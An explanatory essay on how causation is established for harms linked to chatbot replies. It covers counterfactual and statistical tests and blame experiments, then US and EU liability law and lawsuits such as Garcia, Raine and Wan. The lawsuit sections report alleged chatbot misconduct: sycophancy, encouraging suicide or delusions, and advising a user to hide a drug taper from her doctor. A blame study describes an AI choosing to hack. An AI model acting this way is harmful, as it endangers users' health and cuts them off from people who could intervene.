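A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls the but-for test perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort, the law of civil wrongs. To apply it, one has to specify what would have replaced the cause. If a woman developed diabetes after taking 80 mg of a drug for three years, the alternative could be taking 40 mg, or taking the drug for only two years. For a chatbot's reply, the alternative could be a more careful reply or no reply.

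The test gives strange results when something else would have produced the same outcome. For example, a user who needs daily tablets to prevent seizures asks a chatbot on Monday whether they are still necessary. The chatbot advises stopping, and the user stops. A friend who was coming to visit on Tuesday holds the same view and would have talked the user into it. Without the chatbot, the user would still have stopped by the end of the week, so its advice fails the test. This is another case of preemption, like Batman's heart attack.

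Overdetermination is a related problem. Suppose the chatbot and the friend both gave their advice on Monday, and either one's advice would have been enough to make the user stop. The user would have stopped without the chatbot's advice, and also without the friend's, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test.

If we describe the outcome more precisely, as stopping on Monday, the chatbot's advice passes the test in the first version of the story. But so does anything else that affected the timing, such as a power cut that kept the user from asking on Sunday.

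### Holding the facts fixed

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a better repair. His example is about two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. We call Suzy's throw the cause because her rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not. The definition makes use of that fact, in four steps:

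1. List the relevant events and write down what each depends on.
2. Check that the suspected cause and the outcome both happened.
3. Imagine the suspected cause away, while holding any other facts you like as they actually were. If some choice of facts makes the outcome disappear, the suspect passes.
4. Drop any part of the suspected cause that isn't needed to pass.

For the tablets, let each of these be 1 if it is true and 0 if not:

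C = the chatbot advises stopping

F = the friend is ready to advise stopping

A = the user acts on the chatbot's advice (1 if C = 1)

B = the user acts on the friend's advice (1 if F = 1 and A = 0)

S = the user has stopped by the end of the week (1 if A or B is 1)

In fact C, F, A and S were all 1, and B was 0 because the user had already stopped when the friend arrived. If we set C to 0 and let the other variables change in response, B becomes 1 and the user still stops, so the chatbot's advice fails the but-for test. But we may hold B at its actual value of 0. Setting C to 0 then makes A and S 0 as well, so the advice counts as a cause. The friend's readiness does not count as a cause, because if we set F to 0, the user still stops on the chatbot's advice, whichever facts we hold fixed.

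| Situation | Is the chatbot's advice a but-for cause? | Halpern's modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| The friend would have given the same advice later | No | A cause |
| Both advise stopping on Monday, and either is enough | No | Part of a cause, along with the friend's advice |
| Both advise stopping on Monday, and the user stops only because they agree | Yes | A cause, and so is the friend's advice |

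In the second row, the user still stops if we remove only one adviser, so the two pieces of advice together are the cause. Earlier versions of the definition counted each piece of advice as a cause by itself, because they let us imagine that the friend had kept quiet.

The answer depends on which events go into the model. If we left out A and B and wrote only that the user stops if C or F is 1, we could not use the definition to distinguish the chatbot from the friend. Halpern also knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and others have kept revising this one. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists refinements up to 2025, including an extension to models where the same causes can have different effects. We need something like that extension for chatbots, because they usually choose their words partly at random.

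Even a perfect definition of causation would only establish that the advice was a cause. We would still have to ask whether the advice left the user worse off, given that the friend was on the way, which is the earlier question about harm and baselines.

### From a rate to a probability

Often there is no record of which route led to the outcome, and the best evidence is statistical. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15 of every 100,000 chatbot users have a psychotic episode in a year, compared with 10 of every 100,000 similar people who don't use chatbots. The relative risk, RR, is 15/10 = 1.5.

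To work out how likely it is that the chatbot caused one user's episode, divide 100,000 users into four kinds:

- *a* of them have an episode whether or not they use the chatbot;
- *c* have one only if they use it;
- *v* have one only if they don't, because using it protects them;
- the rest have no episode either way.

With the chatbot there are a + c episodes, and without it there would be a + v. If we know nothing else about a user who had an episode, the probability that it would not have happened without the chatbot is

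PN = c / (a + c).

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity. Nobody can count a and c directly, because we never see the same person both with and without the chatbot. Two assumptions get around this. The first is that there is no confounding, meaning that without the chatbot its users would have had the same rate of episodes as the non-users did. Then a + v = 10. The second is that the chatbot never prevents an episode, so v = 0. It follows that a = 10 and c = 5, and

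PN = (15 − 10) / 15 = (RR − 1) / RR = 1/3.

The chatbot caused five of the 15 episodes, so for any one of the 15 users, it probably was not the cause. If we accepted only cases where the probability that the chatbot was the cause was above one half, we would miss all five. That probability is above one half when RR is above 2, and according to Tian and Pearl, courts have often used an RR above 2 as a criterion for responsibility.

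The second assumption is doubtful for chatbots because the same product might calm one person and worsen another's delusion. If v isn't zero, c = 5 + v, and the same data fit very different values of c and v.

| Episodes prevented (v) | Episodes caused (c) | Episodes that would have happened anyway (a) | Rates per 100,000 | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 against 10 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 against 10 | 2/3 |
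| 10 | 15 | 0 | 15 against 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 against 15 | 2/3 |

In the last row, the chatbot prevents as many episodes as it causes. The relative risk is 1, so even a very large trial would find no effect on the rate, yet the chatbot caused two thirds of the users' episodes. Without the second assumption, (RR − 1)/RR is only a lower bound on the share of users' episodes that the chatbot caused. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from a relative risk below 2 that the chatbot probably wasn't the cause, as *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) also warns.

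Confounding can instead make the estimate too high. If people who start using chatbots are already more troubled, and would have had 14 episodes without a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused only one of the 15. Tian and Pearl show how to correct for this by combining records of ordinary use with an experiment, but trials of chatbots are far too small to estimate the effect on anything this rare.

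The formula also misses harms that the chatbot brought forward but that would have happened later anyway. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if it made an illness happen earlier. Suppose that four of the ten episodes that would have happened anyway came some months earlier in the same year because of the chatbot. The yearly totals stay the same, but the chatbot has now contributed to nine of the 15 episodes, or 60%.

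Knowing more about the person can greatly change the answer. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 users sleep badly, and six of them have an episode, compared with one among 10,000 similar non-users. The other 90,000 users have nine episodes, as do 90,000 similar non-users. The totals are still 15 and 10. But if the chatbot never prevents an episode, the probability that it caused a user's episode is 5/6 if the user slept badly and zero otherwise. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, makes the general point that a figure from population data has to be weighed with the other evidence in the case.

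### Following the steps in between

A chatbot's reply can bring on a seizure only through what the user comes to believe and do:

reply → belief that the tablets are unnecessary → stopping → seizure

The belief and the decision to stop are mediators, the steps through which the reply affects the chance of a seizure. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019) prove in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* that the average effect of the first link in such a chain on the last is the product of the effects at each step. The result assumes that each link acts only through the next one and that no outside factor distorts the comparison at any step. If the reply raises the chance of the belief by 30 percentage points, the belief raises the chance of stopping by 40, and stopping raises the chance of a seizure by 20, then the reply raises the chance of a seizure by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage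 points.

The errors in the three estimates also multiply. If each estimate could be anything from half to one and a half times the true figure, the product could be anywhere from 0.3 to 8.1 points, a 27-fold range. That is the worst case, with all three errors in the same direction, but it is a good reason to measure the final outcome directly whenever possible.

Suppose we are 80% sure that the reply caused this user's belief, 80% sure that the belief caused the decision, and 80% sure that the decision caused the seizure. If these judgments are independent, the probability that the reply caused the seizure is 0.8³, or about 51%.

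Measuring the middle steps is hard because researchers can randomly assign replies but seldom beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial had this problem. Researchers can get around it by treating the random reply as a nudge. In the example, the reply increases stopping by 12 percentage points (0.3 × 0.4) and seizures by 2.4 percentage points. Dividing 2.4 by 12 gives the 20-point effect of stopping, even though nobody was assigned to stop. As Dawid and Musio explain, this works only if the reply affects the outcome solely through stopping and nobody does the opposite of what they are nudged to do. Even then, it gives the average effect only for people whom the nudge swayed, and researchers cannot tell exactly who they are.

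Many replies do work in more than one way. The chatbot might convince the user that the tablets are unnecessary and also put the user off calling the doctor. A path-specific effect is the effect along one of these routes, with the other left as it would have been under a different reply. Suppose the chance of stopping is as follows:

| | User calls the doctor | User doesn't call |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the tablets are needed | 5% | 10% |
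| Thinks they are unnecessary | 20% | 50% |

A careful reply puts the user in the top left cell and the bad reply in the bottom right, a difference of 45 points. Changing only the belief adds 15 points, and changing only whether the user calls the doctor adds five. The other 25 arise because a mistaken belief does more damage when nobody corrects it. So no single figure measures how much of the harm came through the belief. A company would remove 40 of the 45 points by preventing the false belief, or 30 by getting the user to call the doctor anyway.

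### A choice can be both caused and free

The chatbot's advice can have caused the user to stop the tablets even if the user decided freely. Saying that the advice caused the decision means roughly that the user would not have made it otherwise, and a decision is usually called free when nobody forced it and the person acted for reasons. Both are often true of the same decision. For example, if a friend mentions a job and you apply for it, you apply freely, even though you would not have applied if the friend hadn't mentioned it.

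Some philosophers think a free choice also requires that the person could have chosen differently with everything up to that moment exactly the same. If they are right, there may be no fact about what the user would have chosen after a different reply, but there can still be a probability. If the advice raised the chance of stopping from 10% to 60%, it made an important difference to the decision without settling it.

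A person's freedom to decide matters more to who deserves blame than to what caused the harm. Someone who stops after reading an accurate account of the drug's risks and benefits has more control over the decision than someone the chatbot told that the tablets are harmless. The chatbot's reply may be a but-for cause of the harm in both cases.

### Whom people blame when an AI is in the chain

Ordinary judgments of causation don't follow the but-for test closely. In Lagnado and Channon (2008), *Judgments of cause and blame*, people read about sequences of events that ended badly, then rated how much each event caused the outcome and how much blame it deserved. They rated intentional and foreseeable actions higher on both than unintentional actions or physical events. Other studies have found that people favour causes near the end of a chain, though this preference nearly disappears if only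 the person earlier in the chain broke a rule.

Blame depends on causation as well as intentions. Cushman (2008) found that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by the person's state of mind, but also consider the causal link to the harm when they assign blame and punishment. In *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (Mandel, 2009), causal impact was the only rating that predicted blame.

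*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) included an AI in the causal chain. In five experiments, British and American adults read versions of a story in which somebody hacks bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings for how much each party was a cause.

| What happened | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
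| The human told the AI to make money by hacking, and it did | 82 | 62 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI told the human to make money by hacking, and the human did | 83 | 57 |
| The AI told the human to make money, and the human chose hacking | Over 90 | Under 30 |

When the human and the AI both went along with the hacking, people held the human more responsible than the AI, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suspect that people see an AI as less free to refuse. In the first and fourth rows, people thought that removing either one would have made the hacking about equally unlikely, but they still rated the human as more of a cause. They were evidently considering more than what would have happened without each one.

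The fourth row is the closest to a chatbot that recommends stopping medicine. It suggests that most people would hold the user mainly responsible but also put a good deal of responsibility on the chatbot. The comparison is loose, because the hacker in the story hurts other people and knows that hacking is wrong, while the user who stops the medicine trusts bad advice and gets hurt.

A fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, and in the other, the company never ran the tests. People rated the company as highly causal in both versions, with no significant difference. Including the company lowered the causal ratings of the human user, clearly when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed those of the AI.

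In an experiment that Elizabeth Gilbert describes, a malfunctioning lawnmower destroys its owner's prize tulips. People were more likely to name the owner as the main cause if a mechanic had warned her about the mower. If the public treated companies the same way, a company that studied its chatbot's harms could be blamed more than one that avoided finding out. Carro and Lagnado's results make this less of a worry, at least when a company skips tests it ought to have run. But all of these are judgments about short stories in which the facts are certain, and the facts of real cases rarely are.

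### What the records of one case can show

Chatbots leave better records than most advisers. A log shows what the user asked, what the chatbot wrote and when, and it may show whether the user came back to say they had stopped the tablets. In cases of preemption, the log can settle which adviser's advice took effect first.

Logs are better at ruling a cause out than at proving one. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio give the example of Ann, who took a medicine that raises the chance of good health from one third to two thirds, and who is now healthy. From those figures alone, the probability that the medicine helped her is between 50% and 100%. Checking every step in a long chain of similar steps, and finding that each turned out as expected, might narrow the range only to between 58% and 100%, because Ann might still have recovered without the medicine. Some chains are more informative. If a prescription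 is the only way to get the medicine, and the medicine helps anyone who would otherwise be ill, then knowing that she took it fixes the probability at two thirds.

But a missing step can reduce the probability to zero. If the user never opened the reply, or pharmacy records show the tablets ran out a month before the conversation, the advice didn't cause the user to stop.

When a suspected cause comes and goes, the timing of the symptoms can add some support for the link. Doctors sometimes withdraw a drug, see whether the symptoms clear up, and watch for their return if the patient takes it again. The relapse of the woman who believed a chatbot had put her in touch with her dead brother looks a little like such a test, but her medication had also changed, so the timing fits several explanations.

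Replaying the conversation is a stronger method, and it isn't possible with a human adviser. Engineers can return a chatbot to the moment before the bad reply, with the same model version, instructions and stored memories, and change one thing. Suppose they suspect that a stored note saying the user distrusts doctors contributed to the reply. They run the user's message 1,000 times with the note and 1,000 times without it, and the chatbot advises stopping in 400 runs with the note and 40 without. If the note never prevents that advice, it was necessary for (400 − 40)/400 = 90% of the bad replies in the runs that included it.

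The 90% figure assumes that the same random draws carry over to the imagined conversation. Dawid and Musio also describe models in which the imagined conversation gets new random draws. The answer is then 96%, the share of runs without the note in which the chatbot doesn't advise stopping. The two answers are close here, but they would be 25% and 70% if the chatbot had advised stopping in 300 of the runs without the note.

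The bigger limit is that nobody can observe how the same user would have responded to a different reply. The user would have typed something else, and the rest of the log would no longer apply. Researchers could show both replies to hundreds of similar people, but that would give only an average, probably for people with less at stake. They could have a language model play the user, as Williams and colleagues did in their training experiments, but the model's decisions don't prove what this person would have done. They could also ask the user, but by then the user knows about the seizure and may be considering a lawsuit, which could bias the answer.

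Somebody also has to decide what stays the same in the imagined version. Dawid and Musio call this "a matter of imagination rather than science", and give the example of American states that sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs caused by the companies' silence about the dangers of smoking. If the companies had spoken up, people would have lived longer and might have cost the health services more. The claim makes sense only if one imagines people living just as long as they did, but in better health. With a chatbot, replaying the conversation can't show whether a user who got a careful reply would have accepted it or gone to ask another chatbot.

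## Who is legally answerable for a remote harm

Even if a chatbot's advice led a user to stop taking tablets and a seizure followed, the company may not be liable for the seizure. In an American negligence suit, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was a factual cause of the injury, and that the injury is within the scope of liability and of a kind the law compensates. In strict product liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective rather than that the defendant was careless, but must still prove causation.

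The sibling case would probably fail because of the kind of injury. Courts award damages for physical injury and, within tighter limits, for serious emotional harm, but people can't normally sue a stranger for the loss of a brother or sister's company. Many of the effects chatbots may have on relationships and opinions will therefore never lead to a successful claim, however good the evidence. The suits so far mostly concern deaths, psychotic episodes and medical emergencies.

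### Factual cause and scope of liability

Courts mostly decide factual cause with the but-for test, under which conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. They make an exception when each of two causes would have been enough by itself. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, if a chatbot and a friend both advise stopping the tablets on Monday, and either one's advice would have been enough, each counts as a factual cause. California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning that a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. It need not be the only cause, but it usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened anyway.

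Scope of liability, also called proximate cause, limits which consequences a defendant pays for. Under the Restatement's risk standard, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one of its illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because it might go off, so the broken toe falls outside the scope of liability. If the user in the sibling case drives off to the confrontation and a tree falls on the car, the chatbot's reply is a but-for cause of the accident, but the accident is also outside the scope because the risk of a falling tree is not what made the flattery careless.

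The risk standard has no time limit. An injury four months after the advice can be within the scope of liability if it is the kind of injury the advice risked causing. Delay matters mainly because it gives other causes more time to act, which makes factual cause harder to prove.

### When somebody's choice comes in between

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a free, deliberate and informed act by somebody else usually breaks the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and the harm. In one of their examples, someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. As the flames are about to die out, a second person deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the second person caused the forest fire and the first did not.

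A user who stops taking tablets because a chatbot said they were unnecessary has acted deliberately, but on false information, so the choice does not break the chain of causation. Hart and Honoré also treat persuasion separately, holding that someone who gives another person a reason to act can share responsibility for the result even when the other person chose freely. Their account is harder to apply to a user who knows all the facts, has nearly decided already, and gets only approval from the chatbot.

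The Restatement has no special rule that a person's voluntary choice ends the defendant's liability. When an independent act also contributes to the harm, courts are to apply the same risk standard as in other cases. If a company was careless because its chatbot might persuade people to stop their medicine, the company can hardly escape liability by pointing out that a user chose to stop. States follow the Restatement to different degrees, though, and many judges still ask whether a later act was a "superseding" cause that ended the defendant's responsibility.

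The argument is harder for plaintiffs to make when a user commits a crime against someone else. One suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to issue a warning that might have prevented the attack. If a court applied the risk standard, the outcome would depend largely on what the gunman had typed.

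### Suicide and the Garcia ruling

American courts long treated suicide as an act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's negligence and the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision killed himself eight months later, and the Supreme Court held that the railway's negligence was not the proximate cause of his death. Courts later made exceptions, so a defendant can be liable if the wrongful act caused a mental condition in which the person could not understand or control what they were doing, or if the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital or jail does.

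The first major chatbot case to test these rules was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that he had become addicted to the app and attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones*. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group involved in the case, says the complaint presents his death as the predictable result of months of manipulation.

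In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025). The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and so decided only whether they would amount to a legal claim if proved. Under Florida law, a defendant who owed no duty is not liable for another person's suicide, though taking custody of someone can create a duty. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son. She argued that its control over the app was enough, but the judge found that she cited no legal authority for this.

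The judge found a duty on another ground. Florida imposes one on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others that they can control. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, and the judge held that releasing the app to the public created such a risk. This reasoning fits the risk standard better than the old suicide rule does, because it starts from what the company could foresee and control. But it settles only the question of duty, and Garcia would still have had to prove that the harm would not have happened without the app.

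Identifying the cause of Sewell's problems at the time might have been hard, even for a professional. According to the complaint, a therapist who saw him did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

The judge also allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over defects in the app's design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not over ideas or expressions within the app. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats the ruling as a sign that software makers may face strict liability. The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell rather than his mother, who was not present.

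In January 2026, nearly two years after Sewell's death, the parties agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit. According to ABC17 News, the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. Because the cases settled, no jury decided whether the app caused anyone's death.

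### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for design defects, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a filing reported by Claims Journal (2025), the company says Raine told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told it people had ignored his cries for help. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

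These points bear mainly on factual cause. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but they don't prove it. They might also have made him more susceptible to a harmful reply, and a victim's unusual vulnerability generally doesn't excuse a negligent defendant. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took precautions, but other replies could still have caused harm.

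Another defence is that Raine misused ChatGPT. According to the filing, as quoted by Futurism, this misuse "directly and proximately" caused any harm, at least in part. His family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used the chatbot in the way its makers programmed it to act. Under the risk standard, misuse is a weak defence if the company could foresee it. It is easy to foresee that a distressed teenager might confide in a chatbot, and OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT to respond to people in distress.

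OpenAI may also benefit from *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to prevent his death. The Raines can answer that they accuse OpenAI of adding to the danger rather than failing to remove it. How far a court accepts this will probably depend on what the full chat logs contain.

### The coordinated California suits

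Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions, including people with no earlier mental health problems. Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court now handles such cases together. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 such cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

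A major dispute in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service. If so, strict product liability wouldn't apply, and the families would have to prove carelessness. The families say OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. A ruling could affect every case, but it wouldn't establish what caused any one person's injury.

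In October 2026, the father of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died that April, filed a suit alleging that ChatGPT drew his son into dark philosophical conversations and romanticised death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If a court accepts this, OpenAI would have fewer other causes to point to than in Raine's case. But not finding another cause is limited evidence that there was none, because families and police often don't know what a teenager is going through.

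Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, much like the woman in the case report on chatbot-reinforced delusions. Because Hill and Works survived, they can testify about what they believed at each stage, though as plaintiffs they have a reason to remember the chatbot as important.

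### A tapered epilepsy drug

A suit filed on 27 October 2026 alleges nearly the same causal chain as the invented case of the seizure tablets. Bowen Wan, 31, took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to prevent seizures. According to the complaint, she worried that the drug affected her speech, and she wanted to be more fluent in job interviews after Amazon told her it was eliminating her role. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) gives the dates below.

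| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 January | Start of a GPT-4o plan to reduce her dose to zero over about 25 days (alleged) |
| 29 January | Doctor's appointment, before which ChatGPT advised her not to mention the taper (alleged) |
| About 12 February | Wan dies |
| 13 February | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 27 October | Her parents sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman |

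The complaint also says Wan declined a blood test to measure her lamotrigine level and that the chatbot praised this decision. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. A test after her death reportedly found 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, well below the laboratory's stated range of 3 to 14. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. No court has decided whether the taper contributed to her death.

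Wan's parents need to prove that the chatbot caused her to stop taking the drug and that stopping caused her death. OpenAI could argue that she already wanted to stop and would have done so without a chatbot. It could also argue that people who take their medicine sometimes die of the same condition. The low drug level helps her parents prove the second link but not the first, for which the chat logs should be better evidence.

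The drug's label calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks. The alleged plan took longer than that, so its speed may not be the best argument against OpenAI. The alleged advice to hide the taper from her doctor could matter more. A doctor might have told her to stay on the drug, changed the prescription or watched her more closely. If the allegation is true, the chatbot helped her stop the drug and kept the person most likely to intervene from finding out. Her death would also fall easily within the scope of liability, since seizures are the obvious risk of stopping an anti-seizure drug.

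Her own choice might still reduce the damages. California lets juries divide responsibility among the people who contributed to an injury, including the injured person.

### What juries have decided about social media

Social media companies have already faced juries over harm that built up gradually. A woman known as K.G.M. sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, claiming they had designed their platforms to addict young users. Snap and TikTok settled shortly before the trial (Bloomberg Government, *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial*, 2026). In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

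The jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. Meta had pointed to troubles at home, but under California's test, a platform can be one of several causes. The verdict shows that a plaintiff can convince a jury that a product's design did lasting psychological harm, even when the harm can't be traced to a single message or day. It does not bind other juries, and it is weak evidence about the effects of social media in general because twelve people were judging one woman's history.

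Also in March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a lawsuit by the state, which accused the company of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The jury based the penalty on the number of violations of consumer law, so the state did not have to trace each child's injury to Meta.

### Suits that rest on deception

The attorneys general of eight states used a similar approach when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main accusation is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice and damage to critical thinking. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement.

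Under Florida's consumer protection law, the state may need less proof of individual causation than a private person does. A private person suing under this law must prove a deceptive or unfair act, causation and actual damages, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in *Garcia*. The state can also enforce the law in the public interest, as the Florida Attorney General's Office does in a suit it filed against OpenAI in June 2026. A state seeking penalties or a court order generally has to prove that the company's claims were misleading, but not that a particular person relied on them and got hurt.

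This makes state suits a better fit for effects spread thinly over many people. But these suits punish companies for failing to deliver what they promised, so a company could comply by promising less and leaving the chatbot unchanged. If a state wants compensation for injured residents, it again has to address whether the chatbot caused their injuries.

In August 2026, Meta settled claims that Bernard and Hendrix describe as much like those OpenAI now faces. The settlement probably encouraged the states to sue, but it contains no finding about causation, so it is better evidence of the risk Meta saw in going to trial than of its platforms' effects on teenagers.

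### Harm that appears late or has no traceable maker

People usually have only a few years to bring a claim. In California the limit for most personal injuries is two years, but under the discovery rule, that period starts only when the person suspects, or has reason to suspect, that someone's wrongdoing caused the injury. The rule helps someone who learns years later that a chatbot's advice damaged their health, but not people who never connect the injury with the advice or who are still glad to hold the belief that harmed them.

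A repose period is a stricter time limit that typically starts when the product is sold, even if no one has been hurt yet. Texas, for example, bars most product claims 15 years after the sale, with an exception for some diseases that are slow to appear. It is unclear what counts as the sale when people subscribe to a chatbot and the company changes it every few months.

Sometimes the injured person knows what caused the harm but not which company made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff developed a tumour many years after her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. She could not find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.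 On a loss of $1 million, a company with 30% of the market would pay $300,000.

Market-share liability would seldom help with chatbots. Logs and account records usually identify the company. It is harder to prove that the product caused the harm at all, and *Sindell* left that to the plaintiff. The method also depended on the companies' pills being essentially the same. If someone became more isolated after using three chatbots and two video feeds, market shares would not reliably show how much each one contributed. Many states have rejected the doctrine even for drugs.

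The loss-of-chance doctrine applies when it is uncertain whether the defendant caused the harm. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had allegedly reduced a lung cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a timely diagnosis, so an ordinary but-for claim would fail. Washington's Supreme Court let the case proceed, and courts that follow this approach often award damages in proportion to the lost chance. If the full loss were worth $1 million, the damages for losing 14 percentage points would be $140,000.

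This could matter for suits like the one in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice caused him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in the lungs. But most courts that accept loss of chance limit it to medical malpractice. Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If courts accepted that description, it would be easier to argue that loss of chance should apply to ChatGPT too.

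Compensating people in proportion to the probability that a chatbot caused their harm would also change companies' incentives. In the earlier example, a chatbot caused five of 15 psychotic episodes, but no one can tell which five. If courts require a probability above one half, the company pays nothing, because the probability for each person is only one third. If each person received a third of their losses, the company would pay for the equivalent of five episodes, which is the harm it did. However, ten people would get money for episodes the chatbot did not cause, and the other five would get too little.

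### The European Union's new rules

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It covers products that companies place on the market after that date, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

The directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health as well as physical injury. Diagnosable depression could qualify, but ordinary sadness or the loss of contact with a sibling could not. Most of the average effects found in trials of companion and sycophantic chatbots are also far too mild to qualify.

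Courts must presume a causal link when a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. They must also presume one when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

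Suppose a chatbot tends to confirm users' delusions and a court has found this to be a defect. A user who develops a lasting delusion after weeks of such replies could benefit from the presumption of causation. The company might rebut it with medical records showing that the delusion came first. A relationship breakdown followed by depression would be harder to call "typical" of any defect, because it has many ordinary causes.

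The directive gives people three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The company's liability normally ends ten years after it placed the product on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear and the person could not sue sooner. Substantially modifying the product starts a new period, which may matter for AI systems that change repeatedly.

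Liability under the directive depends largely on whether a chatbot's bad advice counts as a software defect or as information, which the preamble says is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in 2021, under the older rules. An Austrian newspaper column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of a few minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could cite this case. An injured user could reply that a chatbot that tailors dangerous advice to each user has a fault in how it works, unlike a newspaper that printed one mistaken sentence. Courts have not settled this question, which resembles the distinction between design and expression in *Garcia*.

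### Lawsuits as a signal to developers

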